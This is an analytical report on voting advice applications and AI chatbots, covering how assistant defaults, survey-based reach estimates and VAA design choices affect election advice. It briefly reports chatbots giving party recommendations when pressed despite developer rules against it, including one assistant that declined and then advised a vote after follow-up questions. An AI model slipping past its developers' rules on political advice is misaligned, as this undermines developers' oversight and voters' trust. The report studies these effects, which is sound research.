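# AI voting advice: measuring and limiting the influence of assistant defaults on elections

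## Voting advice tools, chatbots and the settings that steer them

A voting advice application (VAA) is an online questionnaire that compares a voter's answers on policy statements with the positions of parties or candidates and ranks them by fit. The first was a paper version that appeared in the Netherlands in 1989, and almost every European country now has at least one VAA. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, voters have also been able to ask general-purpose AI chatbots, or assistants, which party to vote for. These chatbots will discuss party programmes and often name a party. A few companies build and configure the chatbots that most people use. Each company's decisions about how its chatbot handles political questions affect everyone who asks it one, so those decisions may influence elections.

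### What a voting advice application does

Users of a voting advice application (VAA) mark their agreement with statements on salient issues and then see how their positions correspond to those of each competing party (Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*). On StemWijzer, the Dutch original, a voter answers up to 30 statements with agree, disagree or neither, and can afterwards mark some issues as especially important. According to StemWijzer's *Frequently asked questions*, a party earns one point for every answer it shares with the voter, or two if the voter marked the issue. The party with the most points tops the list, and a table underneath shows which statements produced the score.

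Stemwijzer's editors draft 60 to 70 statements, and the parties take a position on each and explain it. The editors check those positions against the election manifestos, then drop statements on which too many parties agree, since these would not help anyone choose. ProDemos, an independent foundation that receives part of its income from the Dutch interior ministry and parliament, runs the site. The demand is understandable, because 15 parties had won seats at the election before the one in October 2025, and Dutch News' *Stemwijzer launched to guide voters through electoral jungle* (2025) put their manifestos at thousands of pages.

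Germany's Wahl-O-Mat works in much the same way with 38 statements. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, 10 to 25 young people, most of them in school, training or university, draft the statements with help from political scientists and statisticians. Each party's leadership then authorises the party's answers. The Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), a state body, runs the tool and counted 26 million uses at the 2025 federal election. Switzerland's smartvote, run since 2003 by the non-profit association Politools, matches voters with individual candidates as well as parties.

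Smartvote and the Wahl-O-Mat both give the user a ranked list, but their operators disagree about what to call it. Smartvote's *Project & Team* describes it as a "voting recommendation", while bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht 1 Million Nutzungen* (2026) says the Wahl-O-Mat offers only a first orientation, not a voting recommendation.

### How a chatbot comes to answer

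A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. It has no built-in questionnaire or points table. When someone types "whom should I vote for?", the reply depends on several layers of earlier decisions, some of which had nothing to do with elections.

The bottom layer is the training data, an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled this text for three models whose data is open to inspection, and used other language models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5% of the documents leaned either way, and left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one, depending on the collection. The researchers then put 239 statements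 from European VAAs to the models, including one about free childcare, and collected 2,160 answers to each across different wordings. On eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated strongly with those in the data (0.88), and most of the models showed this before any further training. A correlation across eight issues can't establish that the data caused the stances, and the makers of the big commercial chatbots mostly keep their data closed. Still, some of a chatbot's politics seems to be in place before its developer makes any decision about politics.

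Next comes training on preferred answers. Developers show the model examples of good replies and reward it for producing more like them. In the one model where Ceron and colleagues could inspect this later material, political documents were rarer but more lopsided, with left-leaning ones ahead by 4.46 to one in one dataset and 6.28 to one in another. Companies also use this stage to train in a political manner on purpose. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the company's assistant, Claude, for answers that fit a list of chosen traits, among them that nobody should be able to identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also trains Claude on a long statement of intended character. In it Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, ask for balanced information by default and for no unsolicited political opinions. (A voter who asks whom to vote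 for has, of course, solicited one.)

A company can also steer a chatbot through its system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation and that users don't normally see. *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a Korean documentation page, reproduces one of Anthropic's prompts in English. The prompt instructs the model to be cautious about sharing personal opinions on contested political topics. The model "can decline to share them" and give a fair overview of existing positions instead, but it doesn't have to decline. Anthropic reports that system prompts can make a substantial difference to Claude's answers, and a company can rewrite one without retraining the model. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) compared successive versions of Claude's prompt and found a long new section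 on copyright, which he connected to a lawsuit reported within days of the change.

The published text is also incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the company publishes one core version, used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on use other versions, which the company does not publish. A voter who asks what a party promised last week will probably have search turned on, and so will get answers shaped by an unpublished version.

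Web search gives a model access to information published after its training ended. Claude Fable 5.1's reliable knowledge ends in June 2026, so without search it could not reliably describe the last two months of the campaign in Saxony-Anhalt, which voted on September 6. With search on, the software fetches web pages and adds them to the text the model works from, so the way search results are ranked also affects the advice.

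Developers also set rules on when a chatbot should refuse to answer. Before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI wrote that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users asked explicitly. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, cite that statement and report that the models they tried usually gave a recommendation when pressed. They call such rules "soft censorship" because they discourage an answer without blocking it.

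The last layer is placement. Companies have built assistants into Google, Bing and WhatsApp, so a person who types an election question into one of them gets an answer from whichever model its owner chose.

### Which of these are defaults

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's published rules for its models, defines defaults as "overridable starting points" and distinguishes them from hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override. For estimating influence on elections, it is more useful to define a default slightly more broadly, as what an assistant does when the user has not asked it to behave differently. This includes leanings from either stage of training, the system prompt, the choice to search and the choice of sources. It also includes a habit of refusing, whether or not a determined user could argue the assistant out of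 it. Placement is a borderline case because it determines whose defaults a voter meets but does not change those defaults. What the user has typed, now or in earlier chats that the assistant has stored, is not a default, though it can change the advice.

The default-setter is whoever can change this behaviour for all users at once. This is usually the company that runs the assistant, but it may also be a business that builds a product on someone else's model. Anthropic, for example, lets such businesses configure Claude to reflect their own values.

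Most users probably leave the defaults alone, though this is inferred from how the products work rather than from data on users. People can't easily adjust instructions they never see. The settings that Claude's system prompt lists for users cover things like web search, memory, tone and formatting, and none controls how to weigh one party against another. OpenAI's rules keep objectivity as the default unless a user explicitly instructs otherwise. And someone who asks a chatbot for voting advice may well not know enough about the parties to notice that an answer needs correcting.

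### Where the two tools differ

The most important difference is whether outsiders can see the method. The bpb and ProDemos publish their matching rules (the formulas that turn answers into a ranking), so a patient user could calculate the result by hand. Early Dutch users did this with the original booklet, which, according to ProDemos' *About the StemWijzer*, contained 60 quotations from election platforms and a scoring table. Atkinson and Saproza argue that with a chatbot, the effect of the developer's values on party recommendations is "all but impossible to trace".

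A published method can still be biased. Smartvote acknowledges in *Voting recommendation* that the percentage a voter sees depends on the formula, and it has replaced the one it used until 2025. Using Smartvote's data, *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) identifies 11 vulnerabilities through which candidates, platform operators or question designers could manipulate the recommendations. So VAAs also have defaults that someone chooses. Their advantage is that researchers can find such weaknesses and the operator can fix them.

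VAAs also ask everyone the same fixed questions. This makes their results repeatable, but editors decide which issues matter, and StemWijzer may miss recent events because its editors start months ahead. A chatbot lets voters start from whatever they care about, in ordinary language. Atkinson and Saproza expect this to help people with little interest in politics, whom VAAs mostly fail to attract. But a chatbot's output is probabilistic, so two people with identical views may get different advice.

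A voting advice application serves one election. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, for example, puts a new Wahl-O-Mat online a few weeks before each vote. People use chatbots all year for recipes, homework and health questions, and a change made for everyday convenience also affects political answers. The Fable 5.1 prompt, for instance, includes an instruction to keep disclaimers and caveats brief. This is presumably meant to make answers less tiresome, but it could also shorten the caveats attached to a remark about a party.

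Finally, public or non-profit bodies run the three VAAs described here, while commercial companies run the main chatbots. Public ownership doesn't guarantee neutrality, because a state agency answers to a government. The Wahl-O-Mat is protected more by its procedure, which includes a scientific advisory board and answers authorised by the parties. Parties ordinarily have no such say over how a chatbot describes them.

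### Influence, bias, inaccuracy and intent

The influence of an assistant's default on an election is how much the result would differ if the default-setter had chosen another default and everything else had stayed the same. Any estimate of this influence has to name the alternative default. For example, an assistant that recommends parties might instead have refused to, or might have ranked them by another method, and comparisons with these two alternatives will give different numbers.

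Atkinson and Saproza gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate, and had it pick a party for each voter. It picked the far-right AfD for 29% of them. The benchmark for comparison, a simple calculation from party positions as coded by country experts, picked the AfD for about 20%. Gemini was therefore biased towards the AfD relative to that benchmark. The experiment did not affect any votes, because the respondents had already voted and never saw the advice. It also does not show that Gemini had its facts wrong, since Gemini may have weighed the three issues differently. Atkinson and Saproza consider unintentional causes the most plausible, for example that the AfD's heavy media coverage has given it a larger place in the training data.

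How biased a model appears also depends on the test used. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Its 2025 test checked whether models respond equally well to requests from opposing sides, mostly on American topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model from the same family as the one in the German study, scored 97%. But a model could get a perfect score on this test and still name one party far too often.

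An unbiased assistant can have a great deal of influence, and some of it may be welcome. For just over half of the German respondents, the party Gemini chose was closer to their views on the three issues than the party they had voted for. Political scientists call this closeness congruence. If all those people had followed the advice, the election result would have changed a lot, and they would have been better represented by that measure. Even a badly biased assistant has no effect on an election if nobody consults it.

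Factual mistakes matter most when they all favor the same side. Errors by voters who misjudge parties independently will partly cancel out, but correlated errors, which many voters make because they relied on the same adviser, will not. Intent matters for blame and perhaps for the law, but an accidental tilt moves as many votes as a deliberate one of the same size. OpenAI promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity", but keeping that promise would not prevent accidental tilts.

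### What has to be measured

Estimating influence requires four quantities. The first is reach, the share of voters who consult a given source of advice before an election. The Wahl-O-Mat's 26 million uses do not measure reach, because they include repeat visits by the same people.

Advice share is the share of advice-seekers to whom the source recommends a given party first. A default matters to the extent that this share would change under a different default. If a party would top the list for 20% of users under any reasonable setting, its 20% share is not due to the setting.

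The follow rate is the share of advice-seekers who vote as advised because of the advice. It is hard to measure because people may vote for the recommended party anyway. Over a third of the German respondents had already voted, without Gemini's advice, for the party it picked. A survey that counted agreement between advice and vote would have attributed all of those votes to Gemini's influence.

The fourth quantity is the number of independent advisers. If voters spread their questions over several assistants that lean in different directions, the leanings partly offset one another, which can't happen if everyone asks the same assistant. Counting companies may overstate the variety, though, because assistants from rival firms could still lean the same way. Ceron and colleagues found highly similar political stances in training datasets that different developers had compiled separately.

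## Counting the voters who ask

Published estimates of reach often count something easier to measure than voters who sought advice, such as website visits or people who use AI for any purpose. The wrong substitute can make an estimate for chatbots twenty times too high, even if the survey behind it has no errors.

### Surveys and session counts for voting advice applications

The best evidence on VAAs comes from national election studies, the academic surveys that many democracies run around each election. *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2026) compiles the studies that asked about VAAs, covering 48 elections in 15 countries between 2003 and 2024. In the latest study from each country since 2020, self-reported use ranged from 20% in Switzerland to 68% in Finland, both in 2023. *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* (Germann,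 Cioroianu and colleagues) reports that more than half of voters used a VAA before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. The share was about a third in Belgium and Iceland, a fifth in Germany, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand, and a tenth in Canada and Greece. Use has grown over time in most of these countries and tends to be higher where there are more parties.

Even these figures need checking. Germann and colleagues put Finland at about a third, half of what Garzia and Ferreira da Silva found. The difference may come from the wording, the weighting or the group each percentage is based on, so anyone who needs a Finnish estimate should go back to the original data. The German "fifth" is also old, because the German election study dropped its VAA question after 2013.

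A newer German figure comes from *Bundestagswahl 2025* (2025), for which the digital industry association Bitkom interviewed 1,002 eligible voters by phone in January 2025. Of the 869 who used the internet, 32% said they used voting aids such as the Wahl-O-Mat to inform themselves about the coming election, or about 28% of all eligible voters surveyed. The election was still a month away, so some respondents were probably describing a habit or a plan.

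The Wahl-O-Mat's own counter recorded 26 million uses, which would be 43% of Germany's roughly 60 million eligible voters if nobody had used the tool twice, much higher than Bitkom's 28%. If Bitkom's figure is about right, each user completed it about one and a half times on average. Some people also fill in several VAAs during one campaign, as Garzia and Ferreira da Silva point out, so adding the tools' totals counts them more than once. Operators can remove only some of the duplicates by cleaning their log files.

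The typical VAA user is younger, better educated and more interested in politics than the typical voter. In Garzia and Ferreira da Silva's pooled data, a 60-year-old was about 20 percentage points less likely to use a VAA than a 30-year-old. Each step up in education, from primary to secondary to tertiary, added about 10 points, and high rather than low interest in politics added about 15. People at the far left were about 4 points more likely to use a VAA than people at the far right, and men and women hardly differed. Age and political interest still matter, but less than they did twenty years ago.

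### Four things that chatbot surveys measure

Surveys on chatbots are newer and have no standard question. Depending on the survey, the headline figure counts people who use AI at all, people who use it for political information, people who have asked it for help choosing whom to vote for, or people who would be willing to ask. An estimate of the reach of AI voting advice should include only people who have asked for help choosing.

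In *How AI is shaping elections*, Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen (2026) surveyed 2,137 UK adults and found that 93.1% had used a chatbot, 20.3% used chatbots to find political information, 4.5% had used AI to help them decide whom to vote for in an upcoming election, and 14.1% were open to doing so in future. In an electorate of ten million, 450,000 people would have used AI to help them decide and 1.4 million would be open to it. Yousefi and colleagues stress the 14.1% when they discuss the local elections of May 2026, but that is about three times the share who had used AI this way.

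A Scottish survey came closer to measuring reach because it concerned one particular election. Luxton, Frelin and colleagues (2026) ran it with the polling company Survation in the week before the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026. They report in *From chatbots to the ballotbox* that 71% of respondents had never used a chatbot for anything to do with the election and that 7% had used one to help decide whom to vote for. The true figure for those seeking help with their vote could be a little higher, since some people presumably asked in the last few days.

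Willingness varies far more, mostly because surveys ask about it differently. In October 2025 the Dutch research consortium AlgoSoc asked 1,220 people how likely they were to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports that 10% were likely to and another 13% said maybe. In the US, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 37% would be comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate in the midterm elections. Bitkom reports that 43% of eligible German voters would like advice from an AI before deciding, though elsewhere on the same page it describes them as people who could imagine it. These figures can't be used to compare countries, because many people who are comfortable with the idea of asking an AI will never do it.

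Two American polls on political information disagree even more. In May 2026 the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, found that only 9% of voters had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*. In Verasight's March poll, 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves 44% who did. Verasight's question began "When using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics" and offered a list of reasons, with "never" as one of the options. The question is phrased as if respondents use chatbots, and listing concrete tasks such as fact-checking may also remind people of occasions they would otherwise forget. The wording probably explains some of the gap, but it isn't possible to say how much.

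It can also be hard to tell a request for information from a request for a recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a Baltimore man who photographed his ballot, asked Claude for bullet points on each candidate, checked some of the links and then filled the ballot in. He might well tell an interviewer that he had only looked for information. A Los Angeles woman in the same report asked Claude whom to vote for, and it declined to say. When she then asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor. A good survey would therefore ask both what the voter wanted from the assistant and whether it named a party or candidate.

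For comparison, the table includes two national figures for AI use in general. About half of US adults use chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people. In Germany, 58% use AI, according to Bitkom's *Ein Drittel nutzt KI mindestens einmal pro Woche* (2026).

| Country | Use AI at all | Use it for political information | Have asked for help choosing | Willing or likely to ask |
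| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK, 2026 (Yousefi and colleagues) | 93.1% | 20.3% | 4.5% | 14.1% |
| Scotland, 2026 (Luxton and colleagues) | – | up to 29% | 7% | – |
| US, 2026 | about 50% (Gottfried and colleagues) | 9% (Anchor Change) or 44% (Verasight) | – | 37% (Verasight) |
| Germany | 58% in 2026 (Bitkom) | – | – | 43% in 2025 (Bitkom) |
| Netherlands, 2025 (AlgoSoc) | – | – | – | 10% |

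For Britain in 2026, a reach of 4% to 7% for AI voting advice is a reasonable starting point, far below the reach of voting advice applications (VAAs) in the countries where they are most popular.

### From a percentage to a number of voters

AlgoSoc estimated from its 10% figure that 1.8 million Dutch citizens could be asking a chatbot for advice, but that is a tenth of the whole population, including children. The Netherlands has roughly 13 million eligible voters, so the estimate should be about 1.3 million, and not all of those people will vote.

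A British estimate has a similar problem. The think tank Demos and the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,005 UK adults in the week before the May 2026 elections (Opinium, *AI, elections and online misinformation*, 2026). One in five had used a chatbot or AI search service to find information about the elections, equivalent to more than 10 million adults (Local Government Lawyer, 2026). Many of those adults had no election in their area or did not vote. The figure also covers any information about the elections, so it doesn't measure the reach of voting advice.

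An unrepresentative sample can distort an estimate more than sampling error does. Yousefi and colleagues matched their respondents to the UK population on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on technology use, and the share who used chatbots, 93.1%, is suspiciously high. If the true share were 60%, and chatbot users elsewhere behaved like those in the sample, the share of people who had asked for help with their vote would fall from 4.5% to 2.9%. That drop is larger than the sampling error, which is a little under one percentage point either way.

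Other errors push estimates down. AlgoSoc warns that people under-report behaviour they think others disapprove of, and many people disapprove of AI voting advice. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 73% of US respondents said publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to recommend how to vote, and 8% said they should be. People may also fail to notice that they have used AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries above search results, while another 10% were not sure whether they had.

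Some surveys leave out AI. In July 2026 the Brazilian polling institute Datafolha asked 2,004 people whose opinions would influence their vote for president. In its *Intenção de voto para presidente 2026* (2026), 38% named journalists, 36% close friends, 32% people they follow on social media and 23% church leaders, but AI was not among the options. The results are a useful indication of how many voters admit to being influenced by anyone, but they don't measure how many consult a chatbot.

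Estimates also go out of date quickly. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports, from a survey taken a week after the July 2024 UK general election, that up to 13% of eligible voters may have used conversational AI for information relevant to their choice. Yousefi and colleagues compare their figure of 20.3% with another 2024 estimate of 9% and suggest that use may have more than doubled, though the increase from 13% would be about half.

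In Japan, the share of people aged 20 and over who had used generative AI rose from 26.7% to 52.2% in a year, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026). The share for the whole new survey was 58.8%, but comparing that with the earlier 26.7% exaggerates the growth, because the ministry had added 15- to 19-year-olds, most of whom were too young to vote.

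Counts from the platforms have the same weakness as VAA session counts. Before Japan's general election of February 2026, the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun counted 4,700 posts in January in which users asked Grok, the assistant on the social network X, about the election. Komine and Hamada (2026) report in *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election* that many were questions about candidates' records and positions, while others were requests for fact-checks or seat predictions. One person can write many posts, and the count misses all private conversations. According to Anchor Change, Google announced in May 2026 that its AI search summaries reach 2.5 billion users. That is a count of people, but it covers every subject and every country where the feature runs.

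### Which voters ask chatbots

Young people are the most likely to ask. In the AlgoSoc survey, 17.2% of those aged 18 to 34 were likely to ask AI for voting advice, against 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. Luxton and colleagues found that 13% of Scots aged 16 to 24 and 10% of those aged 25 to 34 had actually used a chatbot to help them decide, against 7% overall. Young people usually vote less, so the share of voters who ask is probably a little lower than the share of adults who do. Yousefi and colleagues, however, found no significant age differences in political use of chatbots, which may be another consequence of a sample in which nearly everyone already used them.

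There is less evidence on education and political interest, the other traits that distinguish VAA users. One American poll suggests that chatbots, like VAAs, may miss the voters who have the most left to decide. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 9% of those undecided between the parties in the congressional elections. These undecided voters were also less likely to look for information from any source. If they are less likely to ask chatbots for advice as well, multiplying the number of undecided voters by chatbots' overall reach would overstate how many of them chatbots advise.

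Supporters of different parties may also ask chatbots about politics at different rates. In the UK survey, 23.9% of Reform UK supporters used chatbots for political information, compared with 14% of Green supporters and between 21% and 23% of supporters of the other main parties. The voters exposed to an assistant's default are therefore a somewhat different mix from the electorate.

### How users divide among assistants

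Each company sets only its own chatbot's defaults, so the reach of chatbots has to be broken down by company. ChatGPT is well ahead. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults use it, up from 34% a year earlier, while about a quarter use Gemini and one in ten or fewer use Grok or Claude. Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI fall in between. Only about half of adults use any chatbot, so nearly nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT. In the UK survey the figures were 75.9% for ChatGPT, 29.7% for Gemini and 27.2% for Copilot. Bitkom (2026) describes the German market as dominated by large US providers, and in Cetic.br's *Painel TIC*, ChatGPT is the generative AI tool that Brazilian internet users mention most.

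These percentages overlap because many people use several assistants, so they are not shares of the advice given. Suppose the 4.5% of UK adults who had asked AI about their vote choose assistants as other users do. If all the ChatGPT users among them asked ChatGPT, it would reach about 3.7% of adults. If they instead divided their questions evenly among the assistants they use, ChatGPT's share would be equivalent to about 2.5% of adults. Either way, more than half of the advice would depend on one company's defaults.

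However, people who seek voting advice may not choose an assistant the way other users do. A voter whose usual assistant declines to recommend a party can ask another. Trust could also affect their choice, since 32.8% of the UK respondents rated Grok extremely untrustworthy for political information, and ChatGPT was the most trusted. To find out, researchers would have to ask survey respondents which assistant they consulted about their vote.

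If AI search summaries count as voting advice, Google's defaults may reach more voters than OpenAI's. Yousefi and colleagues found that 24.6% of UK adults get political information from the AI summaries above search results, more than get it from all chatbots combined. In the US, 62% of the registered voters in the Caucus AI poll expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. But a summary of a candidate's record is not a recommendation, and Caucus AI notes that it is unclear how many political searches produce a summary.

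## How a designer's choices change the advice

An adviser's influence depends on both its reach and what it recommends. Researchers can test how design choices affect the recommendations of voting advice applications (VAAs), because the makers usually publish the statements, the parties' answers and the formula. They can change one choice, rerun the calculation and count how many users get a different party. Outsiders can't change a chatbot's settings one at a time in this way. Researchers have run such tests on VAAs since at least 2009, and have found that the advice depends heavily on choices that were not intended to help any party.

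### One voter, three parties, three answers

Suppose a VAA has four statements and a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). A voter completely agrees with all four (5, 5, 5, 5). Party A matches the voter on the first three but completely disagrees with the fourth (5, 5, 5, 1). Party B mildly agrees with all four (4, 4, 4, 4). Party C answers (5, 5, 3, 4).

Which party is closest depends on the matching rule. *Empowering Citizens in the Digital Age*, Bruinsma's doctoral thesis on VAA design, describes three common rules. The simplest counts the statements on which voter and party give the same answer. Another adds up the gaps between their answers. The third, straight-line distance, squares each gap, adds the squares and takes the square root of the total. For Party C the gaps are 0, 0, 2 and 1, so the summed difference is 3 and the straight-line distance is √(0 + 0 +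 4 + 1), or about 2.24.

| Matching rule | Party A | Party B | Party C | Comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact agreements (more is better) | 3 | 0 | 2 | A |
| Summed differences (less is better) | 4 | 4 | 3 | C |
| Straight-line distance (less is better) | 4 | 2 | 2.24 | B |

All three rules have been used in real elections. According to *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, StemWijzer counts agreements, the Wahl-O-Mat sums differences, and Smartvote used straight-line distance in the Swiss elections of 2019 and 2023.

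All three rules are defensible. Counting only exact agreements gives Party B no credit for being close on every statement. Summing the gaps treats B's four gaps of 1 as equal to A's single gap of 4. Squaring the gaps before summing gives large ones more weight, so A's gap contributes 16 and B's four together contribute only 4. A voter who could tolerate one serious disagreement might prefer counting agreements, and a voter who couldn't might prefer squaring.

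### Which statements to include

If the editors drop the fourth statement, Party A matches the voter on all the remaining statements and wins under all three rules. They might do this because test users found the statement confusing, without considering the effect on Party A.

In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) measured how the choice of statements changes the advice given by Doe De Stemtest, a Flemish voting advice application. Political scientists from four universities had drafted 50 statements for the 2007 election, balanced them across issues and collected the parties' answers, but the final version had room for only 36. A random sample of 1,000 Dutch-speaking Belgians answered all 50. There are about 937 billion ways to choose 36 statements from 50, so Walgrave and colleagues drew 500,000 of these combinations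 at random and calculated which party each respondent would match best under each one.

With the same voters, party answers and matching rule, the Christian democratic list came first for between 5% and 32% of respondents, depending on the selection used. The liberal list ranged from 0.3% to 23%, and the far-right Vlaams Belang from 4% to 26%.

Those are the extremes of half a million draws. The Christian democrats averaged 16%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so roughly two thirds of the draws put them between 12% and 20%. That narrower range is a better guide to how much difference an ordinary, well-meaning designer makes. But all the draws came from the same 50 statements, and any two shared at least 22. Statements drafted independently by different teams would probably overlap less, and the results could differ more.

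Comparisons of finished tools suggest that design choices change the advice. Walgrave and colleagues cite a study of the 2006 Dutch election in which StemWijzer put the Socialist Party first for 28% of a sample, and its rival Kieskompas for 12% of the same people. Only 43% of those who used both tools got the same advice. The tools also use different answer scales and matching rules, so the choice of statements can't account for the whole difference.

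The choice of statements also affects the results systematically, as Lefevere and Walgrave found in *A perfect match?* (2014). Bruinsma reports their finding that adding statements on left–right issues helps parties far from the centre. When Bruinsma switched statements in a Dutch VAA between positive and negative phrasing, both the users' answers and their matches changed.

A designer who wanted to favour a party could have a much larger effect. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* estimates from Smartvote data for the canton of St. Gallen that choosing the questions that most help a party could raise its share of recommendations by 261%. The designer would need to know in advance how voters would answer.

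### Where each party stands

Suppose a coder rereads Party C's manifesto and decides that its position on the third statement is 4 instead of 3. Party C's straight-line distance from the voter falls from 2.24 to 1.41, and C replaces B as the top match under that rule.

StemWijzer and the Wahl-O-Mat let parties state their own positions. This is simple, but a party with an unpopular tax plan can choose a neutral answer and collect more matches. Kieskompas's researchers compare the parties' answers with their own reading of party documents and make the final decision. Political scientists also estimate positions without asking the parties. Expert surveys average the judgments of specialists on each country, and manifesto projects classify the sentences in a party's programme and compare how many favour each side of an issue.

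These methods agree on some subjects more than others. Wagner and Ruusuvirta (2012), in *Matching voters to parties*, compared the party positions in 13 VAAs from seven European countries with expert surveys and manifesto data. The match was strong for left–right and economic positions but weaker for immigration and the environment.

In *Measuring Issue Congruence in Western Europe*, Gatti (2026) compared three sets of estimates of congruence, defined as the average gap between a party's position and its own voters' views. The estimates covered 60 parties in 12 countries at the time of the 2014 European Parliament election. One set came from euandi, a Europe-wide VAA in which parties and users answered identical statements. The other two combined an ordinary voter survey with party positions, one using expert judgments and the other using manifestos. Across all issues, the VAA estimates correlated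 at 0.53 with the expert-based estimates and at 0.26 with the manifesto-based ones.

| Issue | VAA and experts | VAA and manifestos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European integration | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Redistribution | 0.56 | −0.09 |
| Gender issues | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Environment | 0.27 | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.53 is moderate, with each measure accounting for a little over a quarter of the variation in the other. Party coding is only one possible cause of the disagreement. Euandi used specific statements, while the experts rated parties on broad scales, and the VAA's users were not a random sample of voters. Gatti reweighted the users by age, gender and education, but this hardly changed the results. The VAA and expert estimates differed more for parties on which the experts disagreed with one another.

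The sources seem to agree better on party positions alone. In *Three sides of the same coin?*, Ferreira da Silva, Reiljan and colleagues (2021) compared these positions across the same three kinds of source and concluded that VAAs are a reliable way to place parties. So some of the divergence Gatti found probably comes from how each source measures voters, or from differences in the questions.

### Answer scales and weights

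If the VAA in the example offered only three answers, as StemWijzer does, 4 and 5 would both become "agree". Party B would then match the voter on every statement and win under all three rules, including the exact-agreement rule that put it last on the longer scale.

Rosema and Louwerse (2016), in *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications*, tested the effect of scale length with data from a VAA for the 2014 Dutch local elections. Users and parties had answered on a slider that recorded a number from 0 to 100. Rosema and Louwerse converted the answers of 7,318 users and the parties to shorter scales, then recalculated the straight-line distances between users and parties. With 11 points, 89% of users kept the same top party. The share fell to 73% with five points, 64% with three and 49% with two.

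People might also answer differently if they saw a shorter scale, and the conversion can't capture that, so Rosema and Louwerse treat their figures as a minimum. The longest scale isn't necessarily the most accurate. They cite research in which an 11-point scale measured left–right views better than a 101-point one, because very fine gradations mostly add noise.

Weights give users some control, but the designer decides how much more a statement counts when a user marks it as important. If the voter in the example marks the third statement and it counts double, as on StemWijzer, the summed differences become 4 for Party A and 5 for both B and C, so A moves into first place.

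The formula can also change what a weight means. Smartvote multiplied each gap by its weight before squaring it, so a weight of 2 made the squared gap count four times as much. The version Bruinsma gives applies the weight after squaring, so a weight of 2 makes the squared gap count twice as much. Designers can also add weight by accident if they include two statements on nearly the same question, because that question then counts twice.

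On Smartvote, which offered weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, the size of the weights mattered less than most other choices. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* reports that much stronger or weaker alternatives changed a party's share of recommendations by about 15% at most, among voters who had used the weights. Walgrave and colleagues instead weighted each statement by the attention that each party's manifesto gave to the issue. They intended this to make the simulation more realistic, but it also made the results more sensitive to statement selection, raising the average standard deviation of the parties' advice shares from 4.3 to 5.5 points.

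### Which matching rule to use

The three-party example is artificial, but the choice of rule also affects real users. In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) used the answers of actual StemWijzer users to recalculate their advice under different metrics and spatial models. A spatial model is a set of assumptions about how statements combine. One model might keep every statement separate, while another merges them into a few dimensions, such as left–right, before measuring distance. Most users would have received different advice under another spatial model, and the choice of model also strongly affected how often each party came first.

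On Smartvote, changing the matching method could roughly double a party's share of recommendations, according to *Recommender Systems for Democracy*. The straight-line rule also favoured candidates who gave moderate answers, as it favours Party B in the example, because squaring gives large gaps extra weight and moderates are seldom very far from anyone. In one simulation, the researchers softened the answers of every candidate in a party, for instance from "yes" to "rather yes". Some parties then appeared four times as often, although none of their candidates had changed sides on any question. A designer could choose this standard formula without intending to help moderates.

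Some political scientists question whether voting advice should match voters to parties by distance. Rosema and Louwerse illustrate the problem with a proposal to build a road. A voter who agrees mildly wants the same road as one who agrees strongly, but cares less about it. The directional theory of voting therefore measures answers from the neutral point and multiplies the voter's position by the party's. If the scale in the example runs from −2 to +2, Party C scores 10 and the other two score 8 each.

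One way to choose between these rules is to test how well each predicts people's votes. Rosema and Louwerse cite a comparison in which the directional rule did slightly better than straight-line distance, but they also point out that VAAs are not meant to predict votes. A tool that always named the party a voter already preferred would score perfectly on this test and give the voter no useful advice.

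### How to display the result

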